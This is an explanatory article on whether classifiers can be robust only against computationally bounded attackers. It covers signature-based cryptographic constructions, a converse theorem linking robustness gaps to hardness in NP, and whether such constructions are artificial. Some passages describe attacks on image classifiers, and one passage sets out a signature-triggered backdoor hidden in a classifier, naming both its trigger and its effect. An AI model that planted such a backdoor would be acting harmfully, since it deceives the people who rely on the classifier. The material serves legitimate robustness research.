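# Could natural data make classifiers robust only against efficient attackers?

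## What does it mean to be robust only against efficient attackers?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the object a photograph shows or whether an email is unwanted. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples and make few mistakes on new inputs of the same kind, but they do much worse when someone picks inputs to fool them. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed by a small permitted amount so that the classifier mislabels it. Neural networks are highly vulnerable to such changes.

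Researchers have mostly studied whether adversarial examples exist close to a typical input. A smaller group, drawing on cryptography, studies whether an attacker with limited computing power could find them. If such an attacker can't, a classifier may be safe in practice even though errors lie close to almost every input. Theorists have attached cryptographic signatures to data to create artificial tasks where this happens. It remains open whether anything in natural data (data recorded from the world or made by people for their own purposes) could have the same effect.

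*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) gives a simple example of a successful search. The attack altered one of the 1,024 pixels in each picture it took from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On three neural networks of that period, this changed the label of 22.6 to 35.2 percent of the images, and of 64 to 73 percent in a noisier version of the collection. There are about 17 billion ways to recolour one pixel of such a picture, but the attack tried at most some 40,000 for each wrong label. It held 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and combined them into new candidates for up to 100 rounds, keeping those that raised the network's reported probability for that label.

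"One pixel" is here the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The cryptographic work mostly uses Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ:

HD(x, x′) = the number of positions i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

For strings of bits, the budget b is the maximum Hamming distance, which is the number of bits the attacker may change. A CIFAR-10 picture with 24 bits per pixel is a string of 24,576 bits, and recolouring one pixel changes at most 24 of them. Other work measures the Euclidean length of the change, which lets an attacker shift every pixel slightly. A result for one distance may not hold for another.

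The number of possible changes grows very fast as the attacker is allowed to alter more of the image. An attacker who may recolour 20 pixels has more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose them, before picking any colours. Nobody can try them all, so practical attacks depend on hints, such as a small rise in the probability of a wrong label.

### Two risks and the gap between them

Let h be a classifier and let (x, y) be a random input with its correct label. An unbounded attacker may search through every possible change, however long it takes, and so succeeds whenever there is something to find. The success rate of such an attacker is therefore the probability that an error exists within the budget:

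U(h, b) = Pr[ some x′ with HD(x, x′) ≤ b has h(x′) ≠ y ]

A classifier is information-theoretically robust if U is small. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) use the same quantity with a Euclidean radius in place of b, and call it robust risk.

An efficient attacker is one whose computation grows at most polynomially with the size n of the input, as n² or n⁵ do and 2ⁿ does not. Theorists usually count this computation as the size s of a circuit, meaning its number of elementary logical operations. The second risk is the best success rate within that limit:

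C(h, b, s) = the maximum, over attackers A of size at most s, of Pr[ HD(x, A(x)) ≤ b and h(A(x)) ≠ y ]

Computational robustness means that C is small, whatever U may be. The gap is U(h, b) − C(h, b, s). C is at least the classifier's ordinary error rate, because an attacker can return x unchanged, and it is at most U. Suppose a hypothetical classifier mislabels 2 percent of unmodified inputs, errors exist within the budget for 60 percent of inputs, and the best efficient attacker finds them for 3 percent. Then U is 60 percent, C is 3 percent, and the gap is 57 percentage points.

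A gap between robustness to efficient attackers and robustness to all attackers is a property of a particular classifier on a particular distribution of inputs. Another classifier for the same task may have no adversarial examples, and therefore no gap. This is plausible for photographs, because human vision seems to tolerate small changes well, and a classifier that copied it would too.

C is also hard to measure, because its definition takes a maximum over every efficient attacker, including those nobody has invented. Testing with a single attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports results for two attacks on image classifiers trained to withstand changes to a few pixels. An attack that follows the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest) left 75 to 84 percent of images unbroken,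 while a random search that ignores the gradient left only 35 to 61 percent unbroken on the same models. On one model for larger images, the random search was the weaker attack, leaving 40.3 percent unbroken compared with 30.5 percent for the gradient attack.

Attacks thus give lower bounds on C. Certified defences, which prove that no change within the budget can alter a label, give upper bounds on U. Weak attacks and loose proofs can also produce a difference between these bounds, so that difference alone does not establish the gap.

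### The security game

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the second risk the way cryptographers define security, as a game between an attacker and a challenger who sets the problem and checks the answer.

1. The challenger draws a set of labelled examples and runs the learning algorithm on them. This produces the classifier h.
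2. The challenger draws one fresh test example (x, y) and gives the attacker both the input and its correct label.
3. The attacker computes. It may submit inputs of its choice to h and read the answers, and it may draw further samples from the same distribution as the training data. Every query and every sample counts towards its running time.
4. The attacker returns an input x′, and the challenger checks whether it wins.

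The classifier h may refuse to answer when an input looks tampered with, by outputting a special symbol instead of a label. An attacker who changes the input wins only if x′ is within the budget and h gives it a label other than y. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins whenever h outputs anything other than y, including a refusal.

The difference in how refusals count prevents a classifier from winning by refusing every input. If a refusal always defeated the attacker, such a classifier would be perfectly robust but useless. Under the actual rule it loses every round, because the attacker can just return x. Some systems cannot refuse, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car and has to act on some label. Garg and colleagues treat classifiers that must always answer as a separate case.

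In this game, a classifier is computationally robust with risk R if, for every polynomial limit on the attacker's size, the attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n², and 1 over every other fixed power of n. The definition also applies to learning algorithms, in which case the probability includes the random choice of training data.

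Such definitions describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a CIFAR-10 picture always has 24,576 bits. A claim about real pictures therefore has to give specific numbers, for instance that no attacker with 2⁸⁰ operations wins more than 3 percent of the time. Garg and colleagues accept this concrete form as equally valid.

Garg and colleagues also discuss variants of the game. The attacker could receive the code of h instead of only being able to query it. Success could also be judged by comparing h(x′) with the true label of x′ instead of the true label of x. This makes no difference as long as changes within the budget never alter the true label. Garg and colleagues think this holds for images and voice, but it depends on the budget, since changing enough pixels can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

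The challenger runs efficiently whenever the learning algorithm is efficient and the data can be sampled efficiently, so anyone who claims to have a successful attack can prove it by playing the game. No known program samples exactly from the distribution of real photographs, but the challenger can instead draw from a large enough pool of independently collected photographs.

### Tools from cryptography

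Cryptography routinely relies on guarantees that hold only against efficient attackers. Suppose two people use a shared 128-bit key to encrypt a million-bit message. An unbounded attacker can decrypt the message with each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys and keep the result that makes sense. Every cipher whose key is much shorter than its messages has this weakness, but people trust such ciphers daily because no feasible computer could try every key. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether classifiers could have the same kind of protection. They pointed out that earlier proofs of vulnerability showed that adversarial examples exist but gave no efficient way to find them.

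A one-way function is easy to compute, but efficient algorithms almost never invert it on random inputs. In the definition that Garg and colleagues use, someone draws a random n-bit string x and gives f(x) to an algorithm, which succeeds if it returns any string that f maps to the same value. For f to be one-way, every polynomial-time algorithm must succeed with only negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be very hard. Theorists call this hardness on random inputs average-case hardness. A function that is hard to invert only on a few rare inputs would provide almost no protection. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, so any result that relies on them is conditional on their existence.

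**Digital signatures.** A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key uses it to compute a short string, the signature, for a message. Anyone with the verification key can quickly check that the signature fits the message. The scheme is unforgeable if an efficient attacker who sees the verification key, picks one message and receives its signature still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a different message. (This is the one-time version; stronger ones let the attacker see many signatures.) An unbounded attacker can forge a signature of ℓ bits by trying all 2^ℓ possible strings until one passes the public check. A signature attached to an example can therefore act as a certificate, a part that anyone can check quickly but that an efficient attacker cannot forge for altered content. Secure signatures exist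 if and only if one-way functions do.

**Pseudorandom generators.** A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. This means that any efficient program that outputs 0 or 1 must output 1 with nearly the same probability on both kinds of string, with only a negligible difference. The longer string is still far from random. A 128-bit seed stretched to 1,000 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and an unbounded attacker could list them all. To encrypt a message with a short key, the sender can stretch the key with a generator and combine the output with the message bit by bit. These generators, too, exist if and only if one-way functions do.

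**Error-correcting codes.** An error-correcting code rewrites a message as a longer string from which a decoder can recover the original even after some bits have changed. The code rate is the length of the message divided by the length of the encoded string, and the error rate is the share of changed bits that the decoder can always repair. If a code turns 1,000 bits into 3,000 with an error rate of 5 percent, an attacker who flips 150 bits or fewer cannot change the decoded message. Codes do not keep the message secret, but their guarantee needs no unproved assumption and holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. This makes them useful for any part of an input that an attacker limited to small changes must not be able to alter.

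### Hardness for the attacker and hardness for the learner

Computational limits can also hurt the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is infeasible, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. To show that infeasible computation can be the reason, they constructed a task that a simple linear rule solves well on untouched inputs. A robust classifier also exists for this task, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify one. But any algorithm that learns only by querying averages over the data, as most known methods do, needs exponentially many queries to find it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational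 Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, added tasks whose difficulty rests on cryptographic assumptions.

| | Hardness for the attacker | Hardness for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bounded | The attacker | The learning algorithm |
| What is hard | Finding an adversarial example for a given classifier | Finding a robust classifier, although one exists |
| Effect on the defender | Helps | Harms |
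| Studied by | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody; Garg and colleagues | Bubeck and colleagues; Degwekar and colleagues |

Computational limits on learners are easy to confuse with computational limits on attackers, because research on both uses cryptography and describes these limits as limits on robustness. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A proof that robust image classifiers are infeasible to learn would explain why trained networks have so many adversarial examples, but not how easily attackers can find them. Progress on robust learning doesn't settle how hard attacks are to find either. Lange and colleagues give an algorithm for Gaussian data that learns a robust classifier almost as accurate as the best robust one. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension of the data for a fixed accuracy and radius. The robustness it guarantees is information-theoretic, so it doesn't depend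 on the attacker having limited computing power. They write that robust learning remains far from reach for large modern systems.

Both the attacker's and the defender's computation can also be limited. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare attackers and defenders by circuit size, and let the attacker submit any input, however far from a natural one. They prove that every classification task learnable within their size limits has either an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that holds against every attacker much smaller than √S. They also count a defence as successful if it flags the attacker's inputs as unusual.

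A single task can have both kinds of hardness. Garg and colleagues start from a task of the kind that Bubeck and Degwekar studied, where every efficient learning algorithm produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker almost always defeats. This remains true after they add signatures to the examples, but the new task also has a classifier that efficient attackers can almost never push above its ordinary error rate.

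## What do the known constructions plant in the data, and how much of it is needed?

Garg and colleagues start from any classification task and any classifier h for it that has adversarial examples. Suppose h mislabels a share α of unmodified inputs, and changes of at most b bits can fool it on a much larger share β. Their construction adds parts to every input so that a new classifier, built around the unchanged h, can detect when someone has altered the input.

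### The first attempt: one key pair for the whole task

In the simplest version, whoever sets up the task generates one signing key and one verification key. Each example then consists of an original input x, a short signature σ of x, and the original label y. The new classifier uses the verification key to check whether σ is a valid signature of x. If it is, the classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

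An efficient attacker gains nothing by replacing only σ, because the classifier then either refuses or still outputs h(x). To succeed, the attacker must change x into some x′ that fools h and forge a valid signature for x′. An unbounded attacker can find this signature by exhaustive search, and because the signature is short, replacing it changes few bits and the result stays close to the original example.

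This version has a gap, but it is not a learning task in the usual sense, because the learner must receive the verification key as well as labelled examples. Garg and colleagues object that a learner allowed to receive extra information could just as well receive a robust classifier. Generating new examples also requires the secret signing key, so only the holder of that key could run the security game.

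### Construction 7: a fresh key with every example

The actual construction generates a new key pair for each example and puts the verification key into the example itself. (It is Construction 7 in the full version of the paper and Construction 5 in the conference version.) The steps are:

1. Draw an input and its label (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh signing key sk and verification key vk.
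3. Compute the signature σ of x with sk.
4. Encode vk with an error-correcting code as a string [vk] of n bits.
5. Output (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y, and keep sk out of the example.

The new classifier decodes the key and then checks the signature:

hₙ(x, σ, [vk]) = h(x) if σ is valid for x under the decoded key, and a refusal otherwise

Anyone can now generate examples, and the learner needs no extra information because each input contains its own verification key. Each signing key signs only one message, so the signature scheme needs only one-time security, which is a weak form.

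But because the verification key is inside the input, an attacker could generate its own key pair, sign the altered x′ with it, and replace both the signature and the verification key. Keys are short, so this could fit within a small budget. The error-correcting code prevents this attack. If the code can repair a share er of changed bits, the decoder returns the original key unless the attacker flips more than er·n bits. The input x and the signature need no such protection, because damage to either only makes the classifier refuse, and a refusal on an altered input counts as a failed attack.

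The signature, by contrast, must be short. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length ℓ(n) is at most a fixed power of log n. These exist if some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert, which is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist. If the original task is fixed, ordinary one-way functions still give signatures of, say, about √n bits. This is enough for a gap, since √n is much smaller than er·n when n is large.

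### Theorem 8 and its proof

In the notation of the previous section, where U is the success rate of unbounded attackers and C that of efficient ones, Theorem 8 consists of two bounds:

C(hₙ, er·n, s) ≤ α + a negligible amount, for every polynomial s

U(hₙ, b + ℓ(n)) ≥ U(h, b) = β

The gap is therefore at least β − α, up to a negligible amount, at any budget from b + ℓ(n) to er·n. The lower end of this range grows like a power of log n, and the upper end grows in proportion to n.

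The bound on efficient attackers follows from a reduction that turns any successful attacker into a forger of signatures. The forger receives a verification key and may request one signature. It draws (x, y) from the original task, requests a signature of x, encodes the key, and runs the attacker on the resulting example. The attacker returns some x′, a signature σ′ and a key block with at most er·n changed bits, which still decodes to the same key. If x′ equals x, the classifier outputs h(x) or refuses, so the attacker can win only when h is wrong on x, which happens with probability α. In any other win, x′ differs from x and σ′ is a valid signature of x′, which the forger never requested. An efficient attacker that won with probability noticeably above α would therefore break the signature scheme.

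The bound on unbounded attackers starts from an x′ within b flips of x that fools h. A valid signature for x′ exists, because the signing key would produce one. The attacker can find it by exhaustive search and write it into the example with at most ℓ(n) more flips.

### An example with numbers

The following sizes are illustrative. Let x be a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 bits. Let the signature have 512 bits and the verification key 256 bits, and let the code turn the key into 20,000 bits in which a decoder can correct any 2,000 errors. The whole example then has 21,296 bits. Suppose that 10 well-chosen bit flips fool the bare classifier.

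| What the attacker changes | Bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 10 | The signature no longer fits, so the classifier refuses |
| Only the signature | Up to 512 | A refusal, or the same label as before |
| 10 pixels, with the attacker's own key and signature | More than 2,000 | Over the budget |
| 10 pixels, with a valid signature under the original key | Up to 522 | A wrong label, but only after a forgery |

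An unbounded attacker thus needs at most 522 flips, and usually about 266, since roughly half the bits of the new signature will match the old one. An efficient attacker fails even with 2,000 flips, except on images that h gets wrong anyway. Those flips are more than enough to change all 784 pixels and the entire signature, but the classifier would still refuse. If the bare classifier mislabels 2 percent of unmodified images and 10 flips can fool it on 90 percent, the gap between the two attackers' success rates is 88 percentage points at any budget between 522 and 2,000 flips.

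A smaller key block would also produce a gap. The code only has to withstand the 522 flips that the unbounded attacker needs. If it can repair errors in 10 percent of its bits, a block of 5,220 bits is enough. The planted parts would then total 5,732 bits, about seven times as many as the image.

The size of the key block depends on the budget, not the image size, so the planted share is smaller in larger images. Recolouring one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes at most 24 bit flips. With the same signature, an unbounded attacker needs at most 536 flips, and a 5,360-bit key block would suffice for a 24,576-bit image.

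The protection has a practical drawback that isn't visible in the rules of the game. One flipped pixel makes the classifier refuse to answer, whether an attacker or a faulty cable flipped it, so an attacker can always stop it from answering.

### Construction 13: a classifier that must always answer

Garg and colleagues give a separate construction for classifiers that cannot refuse, in which the label can be determined by checking whether a signature is valid. Each string x has a label y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each example contains an encoded x, an encoded verification key, and n copies of one string of ℓ(n) bits. This string is a valid signature of x if y is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if y is 0. The classifier decodes x and the key, and outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

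By Theorem 14, this classifier makes no errors on unmodified examples, and efficient attackers with a budget of er·n succeed with only negligible probability. Turning a 1 into a 0 requires spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires producing a valid signature for x without having seen any signature under that key. An unbounded attacker can find one by exhaustive search and write it over a single copy, using at most ℓ(n) flips. This works on every example with label 0, so U is one half, and the classifier does no better than random guessing.

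Encoding x was unnecessary in Construction 7, but it is essential here because otherwise one flipped bit in x would invalidate all n signatures and change the label from 1 to 0.

The gap in Construction 13 depends on the rule that one valid copy is enough. A classifier that outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid also labels every unmodified example correctly, and an attacker must alter at least n/2 copies to change its answer in either direction. No code can repair errors in half of its bits, so er·n is always less than n/2, and the majority rule withstands unbounded attackers at every budget that Theorem 14 covers. Theorem 14 is still correct because it concerns one particular classifier, but a defender does not need to rely on computational hardness for this task.

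Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, later built a task where the classifier always answers and no small model can escape in this way. The label is a random bit. Each example contains a verification key in one encoded block, and the bit with its signature in another. The classifier uses list decoding on the second block to find every message whose encoding is close enough to the damaged block. The original bit and its signature are always on this list. An efficient attacker cannot add the opposite bit with a valid signature, so the classifier picks the only valid entry. It needs no training data and has no learned parameters.

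An unbounded attacker can forge a signature for the opposite bit and overwrite half of the block with the encoding of the forged pair. Both bits then appear on the list with valid signatures, and the classifier cannot tell which is the original. Each example also contains a backup copy of the label, which a model can read only if it knows a long secret string shared by all examples. A model that has learned this string can withstand unbounded attackers. Any model whose parameters have at most half as many bits as the string will, for some strings, be wrong at least a third of the time under such attacks. If the attacker's computation is limited, the defender can therefore use a much smaller model.

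### What a certificate must satisfy

The constructions use signatures, but anything else with the same properties would work in their place. The proofs and the failed first attempt suggest five conditions that a part of an input must meet to act as a certificate and produce a gap:

1. The classifier can check it without a secret.
2. It is bound to the content, so that it stops being valid when the content changes.
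3. An efficient attacker who starts from a genuine example cannot produce a valid certificate for altered content nearby.
4. An unbounded attacker can replace it within the budget.
5. The classifier can still read whatever it needs for the check after any change within the budget.

If only the holder of a secret could check a certificate, the learner would need to be given the secret, and an attacker who obtained the classifier's code would obtain it too. Planted material that can be read only with a secret may also help the attacker. Gluch and colleagues show this with public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key read it. They take any task with two labels, attach an encrypted 0 to each natural input, and define the task so that an encrypted 1 reverses the correct label. The attacker attaches an encrypted random bit instead. No efficient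 defender can tell whether the bit is 0 or 1, so every such defender is wrong on about half of these inputs.

The mark must be bound to the content, which rules out many marks that are hard to imitate. If every photograph had the same unforgeable stamp in one corner, an attacker could leave the stamp alone and change the rest of the picture. A signature prevents this because its validity depends on every bit of the message.

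Forgery has to be hard for typical examples, not just a few, even though the attacker holds one genuine certificate and can draw more examples. In Construction 7, the attacker could take the signature and key from another example, but they would be useless unless it also replaced the key block and altered the original content to match the other example exactly. The code makes that too large a change for the attacker. The attacker does not choose which message the signature it sees belongs to, so the 2022 task needs only a weak form of unforgeability, in which the attacker receives one signature on a given message.

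A gap between efficient and unbounded attackers requires that an unbounded attacker can replace the certificate, but safety does not. Suppose the designer of the 784-bit example also spread the signature over so many bits that every valid signature for other content was more than 2,000 flips away, and had the classifier reject anything too far from a properly encoded signature. Unbounded attackers would then fail too, so the classifier would be information-theoretically robust. This is better for the defender, but it leaves no gap. An input with a gap therefore needs one part that a small change can rewrite and another, such as the encoded key, that no small change can make unreadable.

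### From a gap back to hard problems

Theorem 18 is a converse. It starts from a gap, however it arises, and derives a form of computational hardness. The hardness concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check. A standard example is satisfiability: given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", find values that make it true. The conditions of the theorem are:

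- Efficient attackers win against the learning algorithm's classifiers with probability at most α, up to a negligible amount, and unbounded attackers with the same budget win with probability at least β.
- The difference β − α is at least 1 over some polynomial in n.
- An efficient algorithm can draw examples from the distribution.
- An efficient algorithm can check whether two inputs are within the budget of each other.

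The proof also runs the learning algorithm, so that algorithm must be efficient too. Garg and colleagues conclude that an efficient procedure can generate formulas that almost always have a solution, even though every efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding one. This implies that NP contains problems that are hard on average.

The procedure in the proof runs the security game up to the attacker's turn. It trains a classifier h, draws a fresh example (x, y), and writes the statement "x′ is within the budget of x, and h(x′) is a wrong label" as a formula whose variables are the bits of x′. This is possible because an efficient program can check the statement, and a standard method translates such checks into formulas. The formula's solutions are exactly the adversarial examples, so a solution exists with probability at least β, but an efficient solver finds one with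 probability at most about α.

These formulas are not hard enough yet, since some have no solution and others are easy. The next step bundles many of them and requires solutions to a share halfway between α and β. With the previous section's rates of 3 percent for α and 60 percent for β, this share is 31.5 percent. In a bundle of 1,000 formulas, about 600 have solutions, so the required 315 almost certainly exist. An efficient solver finds 30 on average, so it can reach 315 in at most 9.5 percent of bundles. The last step requires solutions to many independent bundles at once. The solver's chance of success is then negligible, by a known result on repeated puzzles.

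The formula contains the classifier's code, so the argument fits best when the attacker has that code. This makes no difference for one fixed classifier, because an attacker designed for it can have the code built in.

The theorem's contrapositive is that if NP has no such hard distributions, then efficient attackers do essentially as well as unbounded ones on every task that meets the conditions on sampling and distance. The theorem does not show that every gap comes from a certificate, because it only requires the formulas to be hard to solve. They need not contain a signature, a key or anything else that someone could check or forge. A signature is enough to create a gap, but nobody has shown that one is necessary.

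The hardness can come from the classifier instead of the data. For example, a designer could store a signature verification key in an ordinary photograph classifier, discard the signing key, and add a rule that outputs a wrong label whenever the last 512 bits of a picture are a valid signature for the rest. Unmodified photographs almost never trigger this rule, and efficient attackers cannot trigger it, but an unbounded attacker can do so by flipping at most 512 bits of almost any picture. The rule is a backdoor, and Gluch and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldwasser and others on backdoors that no efficient party can detect. It creates a large gap between robustness to efficient and unbounded attackers on ordinary photographs, but the classifier's owner would be better off deleting it. A gap on natural data would therefore be interesting only if the hardness protected a classifier that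 efficient attackers could otherwise fool.

### Why the theorem does not give one-way functions

Construction 7 needs signatures and hence one-way functions, while Theorem 18 yields only average-case hardness in NP, which is weaker as far as anyone knows. Getting a one-way function requires a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions. The function maps the random choices used to generate a problem to the problem, so anyone who could invert it could recover a solution. The procedure in Theorem 18 generates formulas without solutions, because it draws an example and trains a classifier but never computes an adversarial example.

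In Construction 7, the person who generates an example does have this advantage, because they hold the signing key and can sign an altered image as easily as the original. If the bare classifier is easy to fool, they can produce the example and an adversarial version of it together. A gap in natural data might exist without anyone having this advantage.

Pessiland is a hypothetical world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) explains that almost no classical cryptography would be possible there. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Pessiland. Construction 7 could not work there because the signatures it uses would not exist, but Theorem 18 is still consistent with a gap.

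For some problems, average-case hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem of Liu and Pass about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set number of steps. One-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm fails to compute this length on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of random strings of length n, for some fixed polynomial p. A proof that computing this length on random strings is at least as hard as finding adversarial examples would therefore show that a gap implies one-way functions. But Theorem 18 gives hardness for formulas that depend on the task and the classifier, and no known argument connects these formulas to Liu and Pass's problem.

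Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap yields one-way functions, and no answer seems to have appeared since. Gluch and colleagues review later work on computational limits and robustness without mentioning one. Two related results do derive cryptography, but from different assumptions. Degwekar and colleagues derive one-way functions from tasks on which robust classifiers are provably hard to learn, so their assumption is about hardness for the learner rather than the attacker. They know of no way to obtain one-way functions if the attacker may adapt its changes to each classifier.

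*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) derives a cryptographic primitive from transferable attacks. In such an attack, a single efficient attacker fools every defender below a certain size with inputs that these defenders cannot distinguish from natural ones. The attacker thus generates hard inputs efficiently. Efficient attackers fail in the kind of gap that Theorem 18 concerns, so they cannot supply the hard inputs there.

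### Could anyone prove a gap without assumptions?

An unconditional proof of a gap that persists as inputs grow would prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that efficient algorithms can check but not find. If P equals NP, an attacker who has the classifier's code can write down the formula for any given input and solve it efficiently, which finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. C then equals U, and there is no gap. This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, so it applies to photographs as well as artificial tasks. When the conditions of Theorem 18 hold, a proof of such a gap would also prove the stronger statement that NP is hard on average.

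P versus NP is still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI published another on the same day. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a square table of numbers, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in the table's size. P could still equal NP. The result also concerns the hardest inputs, whereas a gap requires hardness on typical ones. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96 percent after these proofs. A proof that P ≠ NP would remove one obstacle to an unconditional gap, but it would not establish average-case hardness or one-way functions.

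Aaronson had lowered this estimate from 97 to 95 percent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability for formulas made of three-variable clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. Construction 7 could survive the refutation, even though its very short signatures rely on one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert. An attacker who inverts a function by solving a formula needs about as many variables as the function has steps. If a function of k bits takes k² steps, an algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential in k² can still be slower than trying all 2ᵏ inputs. The refutation does rule out exponential hardness for functions that take only about k steps.

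The short signatures don't require full exponential hardness either. If inverting a function on k-bit inputs takes about 2^√k steps, k can be as small as (log n)^4, because inversion still takes about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

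## Are the constructions artificial, and does that matter?

Garg and colleagues expected readers to call their task ad hoc and to doubt that it matters for image classification. They list computational robustness on natural problems as an open question.

People who call the constructions artificial may object to the bits the designers add, the way they measure changes, input sizes that grow without limit, or the idea of finding cryptography in pictures at all. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

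### The certificate is no part of the picture

In Construction 7, which wraps an existing task in signatures, each example is a picture followed by a signature and an encoded key. The signature and key only let the classifier detect tampering. They add no information about the label, and a person could still name what the picture shows without them.

Research on hard learning problems uses similar additions. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual construction. The designer takes a problem that no efficient algorithm can learn, encodes its inputs with an error-correcting code, and appends one bit that gives the class. An ordinary classifier reads that bit, but if an attacker flips it, the classifier has to solve the original problem.

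Degwekar and colleagues use this recipe too, but they consider another of their tasks more natural. Its two classes are the codewords of a random linear code and the same codewords with every bit flipped. Researchers had already studied how to recognize noisy codewords for reasons unrelated to robust classification. Degwekar and colleagues admit that naturalness is subjective.

A certificate can also determine the label. In Construction 13, the classifier finds the label by checking signatures, but the example contains no picture. These constructions either attach an unrelated certificate to natural content or use a certificate to label otherwise meaningless strings. Natural content does not act as its own certificate in either case.

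Because the added bits are irrelevant, a defender could ignore them. A classifier as robust as human vision would need only the picture, so the signature is useful only until someone trains such a classifier. That may take a long time. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues reported that the best defence for CIFAR-10 correctly classified less than half of the pictures under very small changes, while ordinary classifiers were right on more than 95 percent of untouched pictures. In 2026, Lange and colleagues still described robust learning for large systems as far from reach.

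The proofs do not require the certificate to be added afterwards or placed in separate coordinates. A feature of the picture itself would work equally well if classifiers could check it and efficient attackers could not forge it. So this objection shows that nobody has produced a natural example, not that the theory is flawed.

### The distance treats every bit alike

Hamming distance counts a flipped signature bit and a flipped pixel equally, although a viewer would notice only the pixel. Döttling and colleagues study a more flexible version that gives each position i its own weight wᵢ:

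Δ(x, z) = the sum of wᵢ over all positions i where xᵢ ≠ zᵢ

A weight as large as the whole budget protects a position completely, and a weight near zero makes changes there almost free.

Such weights can remove the gap from Construction 7. In the earlier example, the picture has 784 pixels, the signature has 512 bits and the key block has 20,000 bits, and ten pixel flips fool the bare classifier. In the last three rows of the table, the attacker may flip at most ten pixels.

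| How the distance treats the added bits | Efficient attacker | Unbounded attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like pixels, with a budget of 522 to 2,000 flips | Fails | Succeeds | Yes |
| All free | Succeeds with its own key and signature | Succeeds | No |
| Signature free, key block protected | Fails | Succeeds | Yes |
| Signature and key block protected | Fails | Fails | No |

In the last row, the unbounded attacker needs an altered picture that the old signature happens to fit. Ten flips can produce about 2 × 10²² different pictures. If the old signature fits each of them with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, the chance that it fits at least one is about 2⁻¹⁸². In the third row, the weights serve the purpose of the error-correcting code, so the key would not need one.

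The gap therefore depends on a distance that counts rewriting a signature as a small change and rewriting a key as a large one. A designer can choose such a distance, but with real data the distance should reflect what an attacker can do, and it may match any row of the table.

Small pictures pose a further problem because an attacker allowed to rewrite a 512-bit signature could instead flip 512 of the 784 pixels. Replacing the entire picture and its signature takes at most 1,296 flips, which is within the range where the gap exists. An unbounded attacker allowed that many flips can replace a handwritten 3 with a correctly signed 8. This counts as a successful attack because success is judged against the original label, even though "8" is the correct answer for the new picture.

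This problem becomes negligible for large pictures. A photograph with 12 million pixels and 24 bits per pixel has 288 million bits. Recolouring one pixel and rewriting the signature still takes at most 536 flips. Even if the attacker used all of them on the picture, they could change only 536 of the 12 million pixels.

Döttling and colleagues also argue that any fixed distance is somewhat arbitrary. People may not notice a few altered pixels or a slight shift or rotation of the whole image, and no single distance captures all such changes. They prove that defenders who are uncertain about the distance may need a model that stores more information. In a simplified version of their task, each input contains the label encrypted three times, under three very long keys, and the attacker may replace only one of the three encryptions. A defender who knows in advance which encryption is safe can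 store only the key for that one. If the attacker chooses after training, it can replace whichever encryption the model can decrypt, so the model needs all three keys to take a majority vote.

The general version has n encrypted parts. A model of size ℓ is enough if the distance is known before training, but if the attacker chooses the distance afterwards, it can fool every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2. With n = 10,000, nℓ/2 is 5,000 times ℓ.

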